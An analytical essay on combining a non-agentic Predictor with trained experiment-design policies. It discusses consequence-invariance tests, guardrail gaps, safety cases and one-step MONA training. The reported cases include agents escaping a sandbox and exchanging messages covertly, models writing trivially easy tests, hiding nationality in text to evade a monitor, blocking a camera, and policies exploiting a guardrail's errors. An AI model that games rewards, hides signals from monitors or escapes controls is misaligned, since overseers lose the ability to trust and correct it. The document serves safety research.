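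Bengio and colleagues also state the rule mathematically. They imagine shuffling the possible futures, so that each one trades places with another that was equally probable, while the past stays the same. Reversing the result of every future coin toss is a simple case. If σ is such a shuffle and J is the training loss, consequence-invariance requires

J(Q) = J(σQ)

for every Predictor Q. A loss that favoured Predictors for causing heads would fail, because the shuffle turns heads into tails.

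In one example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the Predictor's forecasts influence the direction. The shuffle swaps up and down. A Predictor that is unchanged by this shuffle can't steer the number towards 5 from both sides, because its mirror image would steer towards −5. It could still steer towards 0, which is its own mirror image. The test can therefore miss a goal that every available shuffle leaves unchanged. Exactly how the mathematical condition relates to the rule in words is also an open question.

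Besides agentic scaffolds, the argument leaves out misuse, honest mistakes, groups of interacting Predictors, and datasets that someone has selected so that the resulting posterior causes harm. It also measures harm with the posterior instead of the unknown truth, so it can't rule out a hazard that the data give no reason to expect.

### Testing a design policy against the rule

These rules apply to the Predictor's training, so adding a design policy does not in itself break them. But the policy's own training would break them, because it rewards designs for the results they produce. Training the policy in simulation would still break the rule against such rewards, which covers predicted effects as well as actual ones. Fornasiere and colleagues also exclude objectives based on anticipated future performance.

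It still matters which consequences the policy's score favours. The 2026 paper does not apply its shuffle test to experiments, but it can be tried on a small example. A hidden bit, z, is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The policy can either read z, which gains 1 bit of information, or toss a fair coin, which gains none.

One possible shuffle swaps the answers, so that every 0 becomes a 1 and every 1 becomes a 0, both in the hidden bit and in the reading. More generally, let σ be any relabelling of the truth, θ, and the history, h, that leaves their probabilities unchanged. This means that p(σθ) = p(θ) and p(σh | σθ) = p(h | θ). The overall probability of a history is an average over θ, so p(σh) = p(h) as well. Therefore

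log [ p(σh | σθ) / p(σh) ] = log [ p(h | θ) / p(h) ]

A policy and its mirror image earn the same score, so the score does not favour either answer. (This relabelling is broader than the paper's shuffles, which would leave z alone if its value were already settled.)

Another shuffle swaps each future in which the policy reads z with one in which it tosses the coin, leaving z unchanged. If the two actions were equally probable beforehand, this shuffle also preserves all the probabilities. But replacing a reading of z with a coin toss changes the score from 1 bit to 0. Information gain therefore depends on how much the experimenter learns, even though it is neutral about which answer is true.

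The policy's neutrality about results is valuable. A company testing its own drug might prefer experiments that make the drug look effective, but an information score gives a policy no reason to do so. The policy fails the test because it prefers to learn.

The bound on dangerous Predictors also does not carry over to policies. The argument assumes that the exact posterior is safe behind the guardrail, and the Predictors with the lowest loss are close to it, but the policies with the best scores may be dangerous. In the dose-finding example from the previous section, the most informative dose for a single patient has an even chance of causing a toxic reaction. If H is "a patient receives such a dose", every policy in the best-scoring band is dangerous, so R_shell is 1 and the bound offers no protection. If H is "the system escapes human oversight", a small network that can only output a dose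 may have no way to cause it. That policy would then be safe because its actions are limited, whether or not its training is consequence-invariant.

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues considered whether Scientist AI might behave like a reinforcement-learning agent trained in a simulated environment. They pointed out that, unlike such an agent, Scientist AI has no explicit reward, can answer any question, weighs many theories instead of learning one reward-maximizing policy, and keeps no record of ongoing interactions. Few of these differences apply to a design policy. Its training covers many possible truths, but it has an explicit reward and receives a record of the experiments so far. Their paper also warns that asking even Scientist AI for plans of action could bring back the risks of harmful subgoals.

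Simulation does provide more limited protection. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) point out in *MONA*, a proposal for training agents one step at a time, that training in a simulator cannot reward an agent for exploiting features the simulator leaves out.

### The policy selects future training data

A laboratory's results can enter the dataset for a later Predictor if they are stored as ordinary records with their context. Bengio and colleagues note in their 2026 paper that training does not reward the current Predictor for manipulating future data. However, training does reward a design policy for its influence on future data.

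That influence does not bias the posterior if the model is right and the records are complete, because the posterior depends on the designs and outcomes, not on the reason for choosing those designs. Incomplete records can bias it. In the earlier drug example, the success rates were 0.9 and 0.3 under two equally likely theories. Suppose a laboratory treats three patients, and the drug fails twice and then works. The complete record lowers the probability of the first theory to about 6%. If the laboratory keeps only the success, a Predictor that treats it as the result of a single planned trial raises the probability to 75%.

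The 2026 paper's mathematical framework includes variables that represent which statements enter the dataset. A Predictor that learned the laboratory's recording habits could therefore correct for them. It would be safer to record every experiment, including failed ones, together with the rule that chose it.

Even when every experiment is recorded, the data can have gaps where the policy ran none. The 2026 argument for accuracy requires the data to reveal more and more about the world's causal structure as the dataset grows. If a policy's simulator models a relationship as a straight line, the policy may measure only the two ends of the range, however many experiments it runs. The next Predictor may be properly uncertain about the middle, but it won't have the data to learn what happens there.

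More seriously, someone could select data to make the next Predictor cause a particular outcome. Bengio and colleagues think this would be difficult and very unlikely to happen by accident. Choosing experiments by an ordinary information score is not an attack of this kind, because the score does not depend on what the next Predictor's answers cause. But if a company keeps whichever design policy leads to the most profitable Predictor, information about consequences would reach the Predictor through its data, even though its own training never rewarded it for them.

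### The policy exploits the Predictor's errors

The Predictor could also serve as the policy's simulator, because it can supply the probability of each outcome under each theory. Training would then query it an enormous number of times. Deep adaptive design simulated three billion measurements for the source search.

Bengio and colleagues expect confident errors to become rare as the Predictor trains, but only among the questions it typically receives. Searching for the highest score produces atypical questions. Suppose 10,000 possible experiments are each worth 0.1 bits, but the Predictor mistakenly estimates ten of them at 0.9 bits. A random choice would be one of those ten once in a thousand tries on average, while a policy that always picks the highest estimate would choose one every time.

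The 2025 paper describes the same problem in other model-based systems, where optimization can find "false treasures" that exist only in the model. Its main remedy is to average over many theories instead of trusting one. This helps when several theories fit the data, but it doesn't remove a network's errors in approximating the average. Bengio and colleagues suggest confidence intervals and more cautious thresholds for those errors.

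A search of this kind could also weaken the argument that dangerous Predictors are rare. In the chatbot example, harm required 10,000 separate errors. If an optimizer could find one error and exploit it repeatedly, that error might be enough. Under the same illustrative assumptions, the dangerous fraction would be 1 in 100 instead of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. This is a worst case, but it shows that the size of R_shell depends on who or what asks the questions.

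The problem gets worse if the same Predictor is also the guardrail and its verdicts count towards the policy's score, because training would then favour harmful designs that the guardrail wrongly accepts. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to selecting for bacteria that resist an antibiotic. Builders can avoid this by leaving those verdicts out of the score, but the policy may then propose more designs that the guardrail has to block. Nobody can yet measure how serious these effects would be, because LawZero is still developing the Predictor.

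### Safe steps add up to a harmful series

A guardrail that checks one experiment at a time can approve a series it should stop. Suppose each of 30 experiments raises the log-odds of a harmful event by 0.1, and the guardrail blocks only increases of 0.2 or more. It approves all 30. If the increases add up, the log-odds rise by 3, which multiplies the odds by about 20. A risk of 1 in 1,000 becomes a risk of about 1 in 50.

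Bengio and colleagues acknowledged this gap in 2026. Even a perfect Predictor would not close it, because the gap comes from the rule for using the Predictor's answers. Developers must separately check, or assume, that the series as a whole stays within A_safe.

The gap matters especially for policies that plan. Training on a whole-series objective credits a step for what it makes possible later, and a step can be dangerous for the same reason. For example, two chemicals might be safe to store separately but toxic when mixed. A guardrail that checks each order in isolation would approve both, while one that also takes the earlier order into account could block the second.

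Blocking an experiment can also cause harm. The 2026 argument assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious option. Bengio and colleagues note that an agent instead needs a safe default action. If a guardrail stopped the bioreactor policy, the culture could starve. In a drug study, the safe default might have to be standard treatment.

### What the Predictor keeps

A defender of the combined system can reply that adding a design policy does not give the Predictor a goal. If the Predictor's data remain neutral, a policy that uses its answers does not change its training, which still gives it no incentive to exaggerate an experiment's value or hide its dangers. Scientists can therefore ask it whether a proposed experiment is likely to hurt someone without worrying that the answer is skewed in favor of running the experiment.

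The numerical bound is less secure because, although the condition that training is consequence-invariant still holds, whether a Predictor counts as dangerous depends on how people use it. A safety case for a Predictor that answers doctors' questions would not automatically cover the same Predictor when it is used as the simulator for a design policy.

Another reply is that the combined system's agency is in the scaffold, where people can inspect it. In the 2026 paper, the scaffold must choose by explicit, audited criteria, which a greedy program can do fairly easily.

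A trained policy can be audited only in part. Its training score is an explicit formula, but the rule it has learned is spread across thousands of weights. If the policy asks ten yes/no questions, auditors can check which design it chooses after each of the 1,023 possible histories. If the readings are continuous, they can't check every history, but they can simulate the policy many times. These tests are more informative for a frozen policy from deep adaptive design than for a system that keeps learning, because the frozen policy always returns the same design for the same history.

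### The defence from narrowness

Another reply is that the policy may be an agent but too limited to be dangerous. This is the 2025 paper's argument for allowing some narrow agents. Bengio and colleagues suggested limiting such systems by training them on data for one task. They did not claim this would eliminate the risk, and they warned that narrow systems might collude.

The defence is convincing for the source-search policy. That small network receives only positions and signal strengths, and returns only a position. It has no information about the people who run it and no way to communicate with them, so its preference for information is unlikely to turn into a plan to resist shutdown.

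Narrowness protects much less against ordinary accidents. A dosing policy could be just as small and still poison a patient. Narrowness is also a weaker defence for a language model, especially one that can send messages or run code as well as ask questions.

### A safety case for the whole system

Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, argue that a safety assessment should expand to cover the components developers add to a system. A model can have its own safety case, but once it is part of an agent with tools and permissions, the whole combination needs one. For a design policy, that combination includes the Predictor, the policy, the guardrail, the laboratory equipment and the people who approve experiments.

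They recommend that people define the goals, the forbidden actions and the acceptable level of risk. Before an important action, the surrounding software combines the Predictor's forecast with independent checks. It can then allow the action, add restrictions, ask for a new plan, consult a person or switch to a safe alternative. Independence matters because a policy that learned to exploit the Predictor's errors could also get past a guardrail that has the same errors.

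The table gives some measures that could support such a safety case.

| Measure | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Closed list of designs | The policy can't propose an experiment that nobody has reviewed | It can't propose a useful one that nobody thought of |
| Frozen weights | The policy can't learn new ways to raise its score during use | It can't learn from surprises |
| Fixed number of experiments | Designers can set a limit on the total risk | Following up an unexpected result requires a new safety check |
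| Human approval | A person can reject a harmful design | Decisions take longer, and reviewers may misunderstand preparatory steps |
| Harm checks on the whole series | The check can detect risks that build up | It requires many simulations and covers only the hazards in the model |
| One-step objective | Training does not reward a step for setting up later rewards | The policy may miss valuable plans |

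A closed list of designs is useful only if the equipment enforces it. Lu and Bengio describe an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment through a flaw in the service that installed software packages. About 1,200 agents also used the service to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, although they were supposed to work independently. A small design network could not have done what these capable, general-purpose agents did, but a laboratory that uses a language model to choose experiments would have to consider every connected service as well as the list of designs.

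Human approval of each step suits experiments that take days. It would be impossible for the electric-motor policy, which chooses each voltage in 24 microseconds, so people would have to approve a safe range in advance. Even in slow experiments, a reviewer who considers only the next step might reject a step that is useful. In the selector puzzle, the reviewer would need to see which readings are likely to follow the first and why they depend on it.

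A check on the whole series could use a risk budget, as Bengio and colleagues suggest. If the budget, A_safe, is 0.6 and there are 30 experiments, each could have a risk limit of 0.02. This limit would block a valuable experiment with a risk of 0.1, even if the other 29 carried no risk. A running budget would allow it and subtract 0.1 from what remains. Either way, the developers would have to show that the separate risks add up predictably, which they may not do when experiments affect one another.

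Developers could also simulate a frozen policy thousands of times before using it, and use a separate model to estimate the harm from each complete series of experiments. This would test the policy's long-term behaviour without requiring it to explain its plan. But developers should include simulators other than the one used in training, since the policy may have learned to exploit that simulator's errors.

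### One-step objectives with far-sighted approval

Greedy design already has a one-step objective, but it ignores preparatory steps. Farquhar and colleagues propose a way to keep one-step training while still rewarding such steps:

reward = immediate reward + approval

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer can be a person or another model, but must give the estimate without observing the action's results. Training then adjusts each action using only its immediate reward and approval.

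In the selector puzzle, reading x₁ gains 0.189 bits immediately, and an overseer could expect another 0.311 bits from the second reading. Reading the selector gains nothing immediately, but the overseer could see that it makes the next reading decisive and estimate a later gain of 1 bit. The totals are 0.5 bits for x₁ and 1 bit for the selector, so one-step training favours the selector. The overseer's estimate for the selector need not be exact, because any estimate above 0.5 bits leads to the same choice.

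Farquhar and colleagues prove that, under this method, an agent has an incentive to influence its current reward and approval but not later states or rewards. It could still mislead the overseer about the current action. The method therefore targets only multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent takes several steps to earn a high reward in a way its designers did not want.

One-step training was compared with ordinary reinforcement learning in three test settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but so easy that poor programs passed them. With one-step training, it earned less of the measured reward but wrote programs that did better on separate, high-quality tests.

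In another setting, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then used the rewritten version to make a decision. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the rewritten version, describing the same finances more negatively for some applicants. With one-step training, changing the nationality did not affect the decisions.

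The monitor that penalized mentions of nationality may not have caused this hidden signal. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded such mentions, and the model with ordinary training still hid the information. They suspect it already tended to avoid mentioning nationality. The result is good evidence that training over several steps can produce hidden signals, but weaker evidence that monitoring causes them.

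The third setting was a simple grid in which an agent had to push one box into a hole. It learned to block a camera and push in a second box for extra reward when trained with a longer planning horizon, but did the intended task with one-step training and good approval. These tests were small, and the two with language models had only two steps, so they do not show how well the method would work in a laboratory.

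The protection depends on where the approval comes from. When Farquhar and colleagues based it on the decisions of a frozen model that completed the loan task, the hidden signal returned. They also warn that letting the agent finish the task in a simulator and rewarding the result gives up most of the method's benefits. Deep adaptive design does something very similar when it simulates a complete series of experiments and scores the information gained, so a builder can't get the full protection by relabelling that score as approval.

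With independent approval, the policy will learn only those long-term plans whose steps make sense to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant. A policy trained this way would probably not have found it. Similarly, independent approval could teach a policy to make a calibration that scientists recognize as useful, but perhaps not one whose value they can't see. A whole-series policy would be most useful for finding such unrecognized steps.

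A one-step objective can reward planning across five experiments if the builder treats the whole protocol as one action. Each step should be small enough for the overseer to judge accurately.

Builders could also choose a horizon between one experiment and the whole series. In the grid, longer horizons tended to improve performance but led to more reward hacking. In the diagnosis task of Kriz and colleagues, a two-test horizon was enough for the policy to learn to identify the context first, which greatly improved its later diagnoses. A short horizon can therefore provide much of the benefit of planning when a preparatory step helps the next experiment, but not when it helps only many experiments later.
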